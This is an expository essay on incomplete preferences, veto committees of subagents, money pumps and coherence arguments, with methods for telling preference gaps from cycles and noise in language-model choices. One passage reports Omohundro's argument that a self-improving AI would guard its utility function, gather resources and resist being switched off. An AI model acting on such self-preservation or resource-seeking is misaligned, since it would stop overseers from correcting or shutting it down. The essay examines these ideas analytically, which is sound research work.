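# Markets of subagents and incomplete preferences, and how to tell incompleteness from intransitivity and noise in language models

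## Preferences, gaps, cycles and noise

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. For example, suppose an agent prefers a pepperoni or mushroom pizza to a plain cheese one, and prefers a pizza with both toppings to a pizza with only one. But it will not trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

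Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its wants and beliefs, has traditionally counted agents with incomplete preferences as irrational. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) points out that the orthodox theory also offers these agents no advice, although incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life. Yet the pizza agent does itself no obvious harm. It never swaps a topping for plain cheese or trades in a circle. It behaves like a committee of two subagents, one that prefers pepperoni and one that prefers mushroom, each with a veto over any swap.

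AI researchers have two reasons to care about agents like this. Some have argued that advanced AI systems cannot have such gaps in their preferences, and have drawn alarming conclusions about how those systems would behave. Others study the choices of present-day language models and find many inconsistencies, which might come from gaps or from something else.

### The basic relations

We can define the other preference relations from a single one, X ≽ Y, which means "the agent likes X at least as much as Y". For any two options X and Y, X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X can each hold or fail, which gives four possibilities.

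| | Y ≽ X holds | Y ≽ X fails |
|---|---|---|
| **X ≽ Y holds** | indifference | X preferred to Y |
| **X ≽ Y fails** | Y preferred to X | preferential gap |

The pizza agent prefers pepperoni to plain cheese, but has a preferential gap between pepperoni and mushroom. A preferential gap is different from indifference. Most people are indifferent between two ten-dollar bills, and would swap either for the other at no charge.

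Preferences are *complete* if they contain no gaps. Someone who can rank every flavor in an ice-cream shop, with ties allowed, has complete preferences over the flavors. Preferences are *transitive* if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z always imply X ≽ Z. For example, someone with transitive preferences who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Preferences are *acyclic* if strict preferences never form a loop, such as tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea.

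Acyclicity is a weaker condition than transitivity, as an example from Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) shows. A drinker who cares only about taste cannot tell a cup with one lump of sugar from a cup with two, or two from three, so she is indifferent within each pair. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three because it is sweeter. Her preferences are intransitive but contain no cycle. The pizza agent's preferences are transitive and acyclic, and fail only completeness.

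A *utility function* gives every option a number so that X ≽ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y). An agent that ranks plain cheese pizza lowest, then mushroom, then pepperoni, then both toppings has a utility function with values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Any other increasing numbers would work, since only their order matters. On a finite set of options, preferences have a utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive, a standard result stated in the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*.

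### Why a gap is not indifference

When an agent prefers neither of two options, slightly improving one of them can reveal whether the agent is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make her prefer that pot. But she may well be as torn as before, which would mean that she has a gap.

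This is the sweetening test, and it also explains why no utility function can represent a gap that survives sweetening. Suppose a function u represented her preferences. She prefers neither the egg nor the album to the other, so neither u(egg) nor u(album) can be larger. Two real numbers are equal if neither is larger, so u would have to treat the gap as indifference, with u(egg) = u(album). She prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, so u(egg + $1) > u(egg) = u(album). She would then have to prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, but she does not.

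Numbers can still partly represent incomplete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a representation in which u(X) > u(Y) whenever the agent prefers X to Y, but a higher number doesn't always mean a preference. For the pizza agent, mushroom could get 1 and pepperoni 2, or the reverse. Read as a full ranking, either assignment would add a preference the agent lacks. Under fairly wide conditions, however, the full set of permissible assignments does determine the preferences, a result the encyclopedia credits to the economist Robert Aumann.

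Philosophers call the reasoning behind the test the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces it, for preferences, to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954 and a version that R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and attributed to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied it to values, comparing a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Some philosophers resist the conclusion that neither career is better and that they are not equal either. One might be better, or they might be exactly equal, and the chooser might not know enough to tell. Or "better" might be vague, like "bald", so that the legal career is better than, worse than or equal to the musical one, but it is indeterminate which.

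The chooser might instead rank everything on a single scale but notice only differences larger than some threshold δ. The album could then sit slightly above the egg and slightly below the egg with a dollar, with both differences too small for her to notice. Adding a second dollar tests this explanation. If she can tell the egg from the egg with one dollar, and that from the egg with two dollars, then the egg and the egg with two dollars differ by more than 2δ, so the album cannot lie within δ of both. If she is torn between the album and the egg, and still torn after both dollars are added, she does not have a fixed threshold. Her threshold might vary from pair to pair, but that account is so flexible that it fits any acyclic preferences over a finite set, including those with gaps.

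### The money pump

Cyclic preferences are a more serious problem than gaps. Suppose the coffee drinker instead prefers less sugar whenever she cannot taste the difference. She prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three, but she still prefers three lumps to one because she can taste that difference. Suppose also that she would pay a few pennies to act on each preference.

She starts with the one-lump cup. A trader offers to swap it for a three-lump cup for a penny, and she accepts. She then pays a second penny to swap three lumps for two, and a third to swap two for one. She ends with the cup she started with and three cents less, and the trader can begin again. A money pump is a series of trades like this one, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept. The trader doesn't have to charge for every swap. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent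 decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a diner with cyclic tastes in pizza toppings pays a penny for one swap and nothing for the other two, and ends with the same slice and one penny less.

A drinker who knows all three offers in advance can avoid this loss by reasoning backward. If she held the two-lump cup, she would pay to swap it for one lump, so accepting the middle offer would leave her with one lump and three pennies poorer. She would rather keep three lumps and be only one penny poorer. She therefore accepts the first trade and refuses the second, which leaves her with a cup she likes better than the original.

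But Gustafsson describes a rearranged pump that still takes her money. The trader first offers to go away for a penny, leaving her with the one-lump cup. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for two lumps, and if she refuses that, for three, both for free. Looking ahead, she sees that she would accept the last offer, because she prefers three lumps to one. The middle offer is therefore a choice between two lumps and three, and she would take two. That makes the first offer a choice between one lump less a penny and two lumps, so she pays the penny, even though she could have kept the same cup for free by refusing every offer.

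The rearranged pump assumes that at each step she looks only at what she can still get and ignores what she has already turned down. Few people dispute this assumption when the pump targets cyclic preferences, but it becomes the main point of disagreement when philosophers try to build money pumps against agents whose preferences have gaps.

### The coherence argument

A *dominated strategy* is a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Paying for what one could have kept for free is an example. The first premise of the coherence argument is that an agent that cannot be described as maximizing expected utility will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not, since they will be good at getting what they want. The conclusion is that these systems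 will act as if they maximize expected utility. That is, they will act as if they gave every outcome o a number u(o), weighted it by the probability p(o) that an action leads to o, and picked the action with the highest total, Σ p(o)u(o).

The argument mattered to AI researchers because it seemed to apply to machines that nobody had yet built. In a 2008 conference talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting, whereas an AI able to rewrite itself would look for all its possible weaknesses and remove them. He expected such an AI to become a rational economic agent with some unwelcome tendencies. It would protect its utility function from change, since a future self with different goals would serve its present ones badly. It would acquire resources, which are useful for almost any goal.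 Even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off.

The money pump, however, is not enough to show that an agent must maximize expected utility. The coffee drinker's losses come from cyclic preferences, which the pizza agent does not have. The best-known theorem in the area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximizes expected utility if its preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions on gambles. Because the theorem assumes completeness, it does not apply to an agent with gaps. Whether an advanced AI could be such an agent depends on whether gaps can be exploited in some other way, and on whether the agent would have reason to fill them.

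### Three ways to look inconsistent

The first difficulty with existing language models is telling what their preferences are, if they have any. A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers work with *choice probabilities*, where p(A, B) is the probability that the model picks A when offered A and B. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) estimated these probabilities by asking a model about every pair of items many times, in four wordings and in both orders. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) instead read them directly from the probabilities that a model assigns to the first token, or word fragment, of its answer.

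Noise alone can make a model's answers look incoherent. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of A over B over C, but its choices are partly random. It picks A over B 60 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time. If each question is asked once, the answers will form a cycle about 22 percent of the time, even though the underlying ranking has no cycle. Asking each question a thousand times would make the ranking clear. This kind of noise should cause the most errors when the options are nearly tied, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier work that found intransitive judgments more common when the items were close in quality.

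A real cycle fits no single ranking, and it persists however many samples one takes. Chawla and colleagues report one from GPT-OSS 20B, which had to decide whom a runaway car should hit. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

Gaps are the hardest to see, because the usual experiment is a forced choice in which the model must name one of two options. A model with a gap between the egg and the album will name one anyway. If it picks at random, p(egg, album) will be near 0.5, just as it would under indifference or a noisy near-tie. If it has some stable habit for such cases, it can even seem to have a cycle. For example, it might pick the egg with a dollar over the egg alone because it prefers having the dollar too, but pick the egg over the album, and the album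 over the egg with a dollar, out of habit.

The habit might be as simple as favoring whichever option comes first. Wasson and colleagues gave five models trade-offs between moral values at six levels of severity. In 26 of the 30 cases, reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. A model with no preference to settle the choice would be expected to behave this way, but so would a model with weak preferences and a strong bias toward one position, so the result does not establish that the models' preferences have gaps.

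Checking that the model always answers doesn't reveal gaps either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness as the probability that a model's choice is one of the options on offer, and a model could score perfectly on that while having gaps everywhere. *Mind the Gap* (2026) comes closer to testing for gaps by letting models answer "Equal" or "Depends". These answers roughly correspond to indifference and a gap, although "Depends" may also mean that the question left something out.

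The sweetening test is more discriminating, and it also works with choice probabilities. Suppose a model scores every option on one scale and adds random noise of the same kind to each score. If it picks the egg over the album half the time, the two have equal scores, so it must pick the egg with a dollar over the album exactly as often as over the plain egg. If it instead picks the egg with a dollar over the plain egg 95 percent of the time but over the album only 50 percent of the time, noise around a single ranking does not explain its choices, and a gap is a good candidate.

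More than one of these explanations can hold at once. Noise can accompany either gaps or cycles, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, notes that preferences with both gaps and cycles are coherent in principle and reports finding the two together in its data. It still matters which of the three produced a set of inconsistent choices, because each calls for a different verdict on the model. With noise there is still a ranking to recover, a cycle leaves the model open to a money pump, and a gap may not be a defect at all.

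## Representing an agent with gaps as a committee or a market

No single utility function can describe an agent with gaps in its preferences, but several together can. In 2019 John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argued that any agent whose preferences contain gaps but no cycles behaves like a *veto committee*. This is a group of subagents, each with a complete ranking, that accepts a change only if no member ranks the result lower than what they already have.

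Economists had worked on similar representations for decades. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) traces the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who envisioned it in their founding work on expected utility but did not develop it. Wentworth proposed that researchers use the committee wherever they would otherwise model a person, a market or an AI system as a utility maximizer.

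### From preferences to a committee

The construction has four steps.

1. Draw a point for each option, with an arrow from each option to every option the agent prefers to it. Options between which the agent is indifferent share a point.
2. Check that no path along the arrows returns to where it started. Count X as preferred to Y whenever a path leads from Y to X, even if no single arrow does.
3. Find a set of rankings, with ties allowed, such that X comes at least as high as Y in all of them exactly when the agent likes X at least as much as Y.
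4. Make each ranking the utility function of one member.

The pizza agent needs two members. One cares only whether the pizza has pepperoni, and the other only whether it has mushroom.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A swap from cheese to pepperoni raises the first member's score and doesn't change the second's, so neither objects. A swap from pepperoni to mushroom would lower the first member's score from 1 to 0, so the first member vetoes it. The second member vetoes the reverse swap, which would lower its own score. The committee therefore keeps whichever of these two pizzas it has, as the agent does.

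The committee also cannot be money-pumped if both members prefer more money to less. Each trade they accept leaves each of them at least as well off as before, so a series of such trades does too. The committee cannot end up with its original pizza and a penny less, because that would leave both members worse off.

A simple method always completes step 3. The committee has one member for each option, and the member for X gives a score of 1 to every option the agent likes at least as much as X, and 0 to the rest. If the agent likes Y at least as much as Z, then by transitivity every member that gives Z a 1 also gives Y a 1, so no member vetoes a swap from Z to Y. Otherwise, the member for Z gives Z a 1 and Y a 0, and vetoes the swap.

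This recipe gives the committee four members, one for each pizza. The member for cheese gives every pizza a 1, so it never objects. The member for the pizza with both toppings objects only when another member also objects. Removing these two members leaves the committee in the table.

The recipe relies on transitivity, as any such recipe must. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) credits the economists Evren and Ok with the general result that all transitive preferences have a representation of this kind, even over infinitely many options, and notes that any preferences with such a representation must be transitive. For example, no committee can represent the coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump. Every member would have to score one lump the same as two, and two the same as three, so the committee could not share her preference for three lumps over one. She fails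 the check in step 2 because step 1 puts all three cups at one point, which turns that preference into an arrow from the point to itself.

### How many members it takes

Two members are not always enough. Suppose the pizzeria adds olives, and the agent prefers one pizza to another only if the first has all the second's toppings and at least one more. Call the single-topping pizzas a1 (pepperoni), a2 (mushroom) and a3 (olives), and the two-topping pizzas b1 (everything but pepperoni), b2 (everything but mushroom) and b3 (everything but olives). Each a then ranks below every b except the one with the same number. For example, the agent would swap pepperoni (a1) for pepperoni and olives (b2), but it has a gap between pepperoni and the pizza with mushroom and olives (b1).

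Three members can represent these preferences, one for each topping.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member | Olive member |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1: pepperoni | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a2: mushroom | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a3: olives | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b1: mushroom and olives | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b2: pepperoni and olives | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b3: pepperoni and mushroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two members are not enough to represent this agent. Because of the gap between a1 and b1, the agent refuses to swap a1 for b1, so at least one member must rank a1 above b1. Likewise, some member must rank a2 above b2, and some member must rank a3 above b3. No member can hold two of these rankings. Suppose one member ranks a1 above b1 and a2 above b2. The agent prefers b1 to a2 and b2 to a1, so this member must also rank b1 no lower than a2 and b2 no lower than a1. Then a1 is above b1, which is no lower than a2, which is above b2, which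 is no lower than a1, so a1 is ranked above itself. The same argument applies to the other pairs, so the three rankings need three separate members.

Mathematicians call the smallest number of rankings that reproduces an order its *order dimension*. It is 1 for an agent without gaps, 2 for the original pizza agent and 3 here. The same pattern with n toppings gives 2n pizzas and needs n members, so there is no limit to how large a committee may need to be. Finding the smallest committee can also be hard. A computer can quickly check whether two members are enough, but checking whether three are enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

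The size of the committee depends on how the agent's preferences are organized. Ten toppings allow 1,024 different pizzas, and ten members, one per topping, represent the agent's preferences over all of them. Some readers of Wentworth's argument worried that a committee might need half as many members as there are options, which would hardly simplify anything because the world has an enormous number of possible states. But if people care about a modest number of separate things, as seems plausible, a modest committee could describe their preferences.

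### Preferences that depend on the past

Some agents seem to contradict themselves because their choices depend on where they were before. Wentworth's example is a traveler who prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. An observer who doesn't record where she came from will see her prefer New York on some trips and Boston on others.

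The contradiction disappears if the observer also records where she came from. This gives four states, since she can reach New York or Boston from either Washington or Philadelphia. She prefers New York if she came from Washington and Boston if she came from Philadelphia. No arrow connects states with different starting cities, because she can't change where she started. Wentworth calls a variable like her starting city *hidden state* and recommends adding it whenever an agent's later choices depend on its history.

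Two members can represent the traveler. Both prefer New York within the Washington pair and Boston within the Philadelphia pair. One ranks both Washington states above both Philadelphia states, and the other does the reverse, so one of them vetoes any change of history. The members are a formal device, and one would not expect to find anything corresponding to them in the traveler's head.

If hidden state let us count every lap around a circle of trades as a new state, even the coffee drinker who pays to go around forever would never revisit a state, and her preferences would contain no cycle. Wentworth's rule prevents this by splitting a state only when later choices depend on how the agent reached it. The coffee drinker makes the same choices on every lap, so the rule doesn't split her states and the cycle remains. A committee can represent a drinker who stops after one lap because she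 notices she has lost three cents, since her memory affects her choices and is therefore part of the state.

One critic asked why a model should separate internal from external variables, since the boundary seems to depend on what an observer can see. Wentworth replied that a variable is external if someone could offer the system a choice about it, and internal if the system cannot choose it even in principle, regardless of what an observer can see. The distribution of wealth among the traders in a market is often public, but he counts it as internal because the market as a whole cannot trade it away.

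### A market with two traders

Wentworth got the idea from financial markets. In the AXRP episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he recalled putting together two familiar claims. Financial markets are so efficient that one cannot reliably pump money out of them, and coherence theorems seemed to imply that a system with this property maximizes expected utility. He therefore wondered what a market's utility function was, and eventually concluded that a market generally has none, because the trades it accepts depend on which of its traders are rich.

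In a small market, for example, Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Alice's utility from p peppers and m mushrooms is log₁₀(p) + log₁₀₀(m), and Bob's is log₁₀₀(p) + log₁₀(m). Since log₁₀₀ of a number is half its log₁₀, a given percentage increase in peppers is worth twice as much to Alice as the same percentage increase in mushrooms, and the reverse is true for Bob.

For a small trade, Alice would give up to p/(2m) peppers for each extra mushroom, and Bob would give up to 2p/m. They stop trading when both rates equal the market price. If the price is 3 peppers per mushroom, they stop when Alice holds 6 peppers for every mushroom and Bob holds 1.5.

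Suppose an outsider offers the market 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. One trader owns almost everything and the other has only a handful of each good, so the rich one effectively decides. In each case below, that trader has 20,000 mushrooms and would sell half of them.

| Rich trader | Peppers held | Market price (peppers per mushroom) | Fewest peppers the trader would accept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
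| Alice | 120,000 | 3 | about 49,700 | accepts |
| Bob | 30,000 | 3 | 90,000 | refuses |
| Bob | 120,000 | 12 | 360,000 | refuses |

Halving Alice's mushrooms lowers her utility by ½ log₁₀(2), and she makes up the loss if her peppers increase by a factor of √2, from 120,000 to about 169,700. Halving Bob's mushrooms lowers his utility by log₁₀(2). He gives peppers half the weight he gives mushrooms, so he needs four times as many peppers to make up the loss. In the second case he refuses, although the outsider offers 6 peppers per mushroom, twice the market price. He would sell a few mushrooms at that rate, but they become more valuable to him as his stock runs down.

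The first market responds differently from the second, which has the same price, and from the third, which has the same total stock of goods. The difference between the first and third rules out a utility function over totals. To explain the first market's response, such a function would have to give 180,000 peppers and 10,000 mushrooms at least as high a value as 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, but to explain the third's, it would have to give them a lower value.

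The first and third cases could be two futures of one market. Suppose Alice and Bob start with a handful of goods each, and a benefactor gives the market 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. Neither trader is worse off if Alice or Bob takes them all, but the market will later accept the outsider's offer if Alice took them and refuse it if Bob did. In the interview, Wentworth described a similar pattern with stocks, although he had no numbers to hand. A market that goes from 100 shares each of Apple and Google to 150 of each might then trade them one for one or two for one, depending on whether the earlier trades had enriched people who favor Apple or people who favor Google.

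The description of this market leaves out who owns what. If an observer lists Alice's and Bob's holdings separately, the market's responses no longer depend on anything unrecorded, but its preferences have gaps. Alice would veto a transfer of one pepper from her to Bob, and Bob would veto the reverse transfer, so the market has no preference between the two ways of dividing their goods. It is a veto committee in which each member considers only their own basket. It can turn down two offers that together would leave both traders richer, which matters for whether an agent with gaps can be exploited.

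### When one consumer can stand for many

Economists often simplify their models by replacing all the consumers in an economy with one *representative agent*, whose choices match the group's total choices. Whether such an agent exists depends on how strict the requirements for it are.

The economist W. M. Gorman wanted a representative consumer whose demand depends only on prices and the group's total income, not on how the group divides it. Jackson and Yariv (2018) explain in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that this requires everyone, rich or poor, to spend an additional dollar in the same way. Alice and Bob don't meet this requirement, because with these utility functions Alice spends two thirds of her budget on peppers and Bob spends one third. Moving three dollars from Alice to Bob therefore shifts one dollar of spending from peppers to mushrooms. In *The geometry of consumer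 preference aggregation*, Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024) consider Gorman's requirement so restrictive that his representative almost never exists.

A less demanding version fixes each person's share of total income in advance. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, lists this as a standard way to guarantee a representative, provided that everyone's tastes are *homothetic*, which means that people who double their budget buy twice as much of everything. Alice and Bob meet this condition, since Alice always spends two thirds of her income on peppers and Bob one third. If Alice receives a share s of total income, the two together spend ⅔s + ⅓(1 − s), or (1 + s)/3, of it on peppers. A single consumer with logarithmic utility could spend the same way, but it would be a different consumer for each value of s. It would spend two thirds of the budget on peppers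 when Alice has all the income, half when they share it equally, and one third when Bob has it all. The market therefore acts like a single utility maximizer while the shares stay fixed, but the utility function changes when trading shifts income from one person to the other.

Jackson and Yariv consider a different kind of representative, a single agent whose utility from the average holding equals a weighted average of everybody's utilities. They prove that such an agent can exist only if the utilities are linear. For example, if two people have 1 pepper and 100 peppers, and each gets utility log₁₀(p) from p peppers, their utilities are 0 and 2, for an average of 1. If they split the peppers equally, each has 50.5 and their average utility is about 1.7. The average holding is 50.5 in both cases, so no function of it can equal both averages.

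Neither theorem is quite what Wentworth needs. Gorman's representative must work for every division of income, and Jackson and Yariv's must have a utility function of the same type as the people it represents, so a market that fails both tests might still have some other utility function over its total holdings. The pepper market has none, as the table shows, but one example does not show how common markets like it are. A group of AI researchers searched the economics literature for a more general theorem and did not find one.

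Even when a representative agent exists, it may be a poor guide to what the group wants. Kirman describes a numerical example by the economist Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers one situation to another, although every person it represents prefers the other. The representative correctly predicts total purchases in both situations, each with its own prices and incomes. A veto committee never accepts a change that any member opposes, so it cannot disagree with its members in this way.

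### What the veto does

The committee resists money pumps because each member has a veto. Under a different voting rule, the same members may be vulnerable to them. Suppose three subagents rank three pizzas. The first ranks pepperoni over mushroom over olives, the second mushroom over olives over pepperoni, and the third olives over pepperoni over mushroom. Under majority rule they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, mushroom to olives and olives to pepperoni, each by two votes to one. A trader could repeatedly swap them from olives to mushroom to pepperoni and back to olives, charging a penny each time. If each subagent had a veto, they would refuse every swap.

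With enough members, majority rule can produce any pattern of strict preferences. Adding up the members' scores instead removes the gaps. The pizza agent's totals would be 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 1 for mushroom and 2 for both toppings, so it would be indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom. We can therefore infer almost nothing about an agent's preferences from the fact that it consists of subagents unless we also know how they reach decisions.

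When a reader raised this point, Wentworth agreed that the result depends mostly on the decision rule. He added that a group can have a veto without holding votes, as in a market, where nobody has to accept a trade that leaves them worse off. He suggested that the parts of a human mind might similarly have a veto over decisions about the things they care about, which would fit the way people balk at trading one sacred value for another. That is a guess, and psychological theories that divide the mind into parts often have the strongest part or coalition win, a case the committee result does not cover.

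A veto also requires a status quo. If the committee has a cheese pizza and someone offers it a choice of pepperoni or mushroom, both members would accept either, so unanimity does not determine which they take. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, an early economic theory of choice without completeness, Bewley makes the role of the status quo explicit with his "inertia assumption" that an agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. This explains why the agent keeps a mushroom pizza once it has one, but not which pizza it takes first. According to Wentworth, the first choice depends on details of the agent that its preferences leave out. Markets also leave the outcome undetermined, since traders can usually divide the proceeds of a deal in many ways that leave nobody worse off, and only further rules, such as a single price for everyone, narrow the options.

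Another objection is that if a committee can represent practically any agent, calling something a committee is uninformative. Wentworth replied that having no cycles is a severe restriction, and a simple calculation supports this. If coin tosses decided an agent's preference between each pair of ten options, the chance of having no cycles would be 10!/2⁴⁵, or about one in ten million.

### Behaving like a committee and being one

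A committee that reproduces an agent's choices need not exist inside the agent, partly because many different committees would make the same choices. In the pizza example, one member could score cheese, pepperoni, mushroom and both toppings as 0, 2, 1 and 3, and the other could score them as 0, 1, 2 and 3. This committee would accept and refuse exactly the same swaps as the one in the first table, so nobody could tell from the agent's trades which of the two it contained, if either.

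The same choices could also come from one undivided agent. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) says that the utility functions might belong to several agents who make up the decision maker, or might be the tastes that one person thinks she could turn out to have. Ortoleva (2008) reaches a similar result by starting from a person's attachment to the status quo. His decision maker has several probability estimates in mind and gives up what she has only for something better according to all of them, so she acts like a committee of forecasters even though she is one person.

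Wentworth accepts the distinction between behavior and architecture but thinks the behavior is evidence about the architecture. If a system really consists of subagents with vetoes, every variant that evolution produces will avoid cycles. If the system has some other design, most small changes will introduce cycles and waste resources. The first kind of system should therefore be easier to improve through evolution, and he conjectures that committee-like behavior will rarely evolve in systems that aren't actually committees.

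This is a reasonable argument against designs with no organized preferences, but it does not favor several subagents over one. A system with a single utility function, which in Wentworth's terms is a committee with one member, also stays free of cycles however evolution adjusts that function. We would have to observe real systems to learn whether they have more than one subagent, and Wentworth has said he would like to know whether trained neural networks or bacteria contain subagents.

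The distinction matters when people use the committee to draw conclusions about the agent. Real subagents could make contracts, and Wentworth, who recounts the original argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, later came to think that they would. But an agent that merely acts like a committee may not contain any subagents that could make contracts.

### Committees that face uncertainty

Wentworth's construction covers only choices between outcomes that are certain. He conjectured that under uncertainty an efficient system would act like a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers, each with its own utilities and probabilities, and he described the problem as wide open.

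The two committees make the same choices between pizzas but differ on some gambles. Suppose the pizza agent has a pepperoni pizza and can swap it for a gamble with a 70 percent chance of both toppings and a 30 percent chance of plain cheese. In the committee from the first table, the pepperoni member expects a score of 0.7 from the gamble and already has 1, so it vetoes the swap. In the alternative committee, both members expect 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 from the gamble and get 2 and 1 from the pepperoni pizza, so they both agree to the swap. An experimenter can therefore learn more about which committee represents an agent by offering it gambles.

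Economists have solved much of the problem for gambles with known probabilities. Their main assumption is *independence*, which means that an agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when it likes a gamble between X and Z at least as much as a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds. They also assume continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in preference as the odds change. With finitely many outcomes, an agent with transitive preferences that meet both conditions acts like a veto committee of expected-utility maximizers. McCarthy and colleagues showed that this result can fail when the space of options has uncountably many dimensions, and they found an additional condition that restores it.

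Other economists have studied committees whose members disagree about probabilities, as in Bewley's theory, or about both probabilities and utilities. Their theorems do not prove Wentworth's conjecture, because they assume the independence axiom, whereas he wanted to derive the committee from the fact that nobody can exploit the system. They also leave out the hidden state that makes a market's preferences depend on its past.

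Uncertainty might also make some committees unnecessary. A diner might be eager to try every topping but stop wanting each one after a single bite. Her preferences depend on her past, so a committee can represent her, but it is more natural to say that she is learning what the toppings taste like. Wentworth agreed that the right model for her is a single Bayesian agent whose hidden state is the information it has gathered. He doubted that all path dependence results from learning, because a market's preferences can change when wealth moves between its traders, even if none of them has learned anything.

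## Checking whether an agent with gaps can be exploited

A veto committee never makes a series of trades that leaves it worse off, but it can miss a gain that takes two trades to reach. Whether an agent with gaps counts as exploitable therefore depends on the standard. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) uses two, the second stricter than the first. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to.

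The standards differ because a gap leaves the agent free to choose either way. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences wants to make each trade that costs her money, so her money pump is *forcing*. A pump against an agent with gaps may be *non-forcing*, meaning that its preferences permit every losing trade but do not require all of them.

### Three rules for acting across a gap

Suppose the pizza agent also cares a little about money. Let A be a pepperoni pizza, B a mushroom pizza, and A− a pepperoni pizza that costs the agent a penny. The agent prefers A to A−. It has a gap between A and B, and a penny is too little to make it prefer B to A−, so it also has a gap between A− and B.

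When one of these gaps leaves the agent with no preference between its options, it needs another rule for choosing. It could keep what it has unless it prefers the alternative, or it could choose at random. It could also remember what it has turned down and plan ahead, ruling out any plan that leads to a worse outcome than another available plan.

We can compare these rules in two short decision trees. In the *trap*, the agent starts with A and can either keep it or give it up for a choice between B and A−. In the *detour*, the agent starts with A− and can either keep it or swap it for B, which it can then keep or swap for A.

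| Rule | Result in the trap | Result in the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what it has | A | A− |
| Choose at random | A half the time, B a quarter, A− a quarter | A− half the time, B a quarter, A a quarter |
| Remember and plan | A or B | A or B |

An agent that keeps what it has is as safe as a veto committee, and in the trap it never gives up A. But in the detour it refuses B and ends with A−, although it could have had A. Looking ahead doesn't help, because the agent knows it would keep B if it had it. It therefore sees the first swap as a choice between A− and B, and keeps A−. The example in *Why Not Subagents?* has the same structure, with mushroom pizza as A−, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A.

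In the trap, the random chooser gives up A half the time, and half of those times it then takes A−. So in one run out of four, it pays a penny for a pizza it already had. Nobody forced it to, so it is still unexploitable in Petersen's sense, but it isn't opportunistic.

The planner compares whole plans. The trap has three, ending in A, B and A−, and the planner rules out the one ending in A− because it prefers A. It may still give up A, but only if it then takes B. In the detour, it rules out keeping A− for the same reason.

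### Thornley's policy

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, proposed a version of the third rule in 2023, under which an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the trap, an agent that has given up A will therefore refuse A− and take B.

Thornley proved that such a policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what offers it will get, and that it can work out what it would do later and take that into account now.

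Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces a choice between B and C. Because it looked ahead, at least one of the two is no worse than A, or it would have taken A. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only by ruling out the option it likes better, say B, and leaving it with C. But the policy rules out B only if the agent prefers A to B. Since the agent also prefers B to C, by transitivity it prefers A to C. Both B and C would then be worse than A, which contradicts the fact that at least one of them is no worse.

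The same reasoning applies to longer trees. Anything worse than a forbidden option is also worse than something the agent has turned down, so the policy forbids it too. The agent therefore never has to pass over a forbidden option for one it likes less.

The policy would not help the coffee drinker. In the rearranged pump, suppose she has refused two lumps and must now choose between one and three. The policy forbids three because she prefers two to three, so she would have to take one, although she prefers three to one. Unlike an agent with gaps, an agent with cycles can't follow the policy without acting against its own preferences.

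### The missing theorem

Thornley disputed the first premise of the coherence argument, that any agent we can't describe as maximizing expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. Writers on AI had often said that "coherence theorems" establish this premise. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and concluded that there are no coherence theorems.

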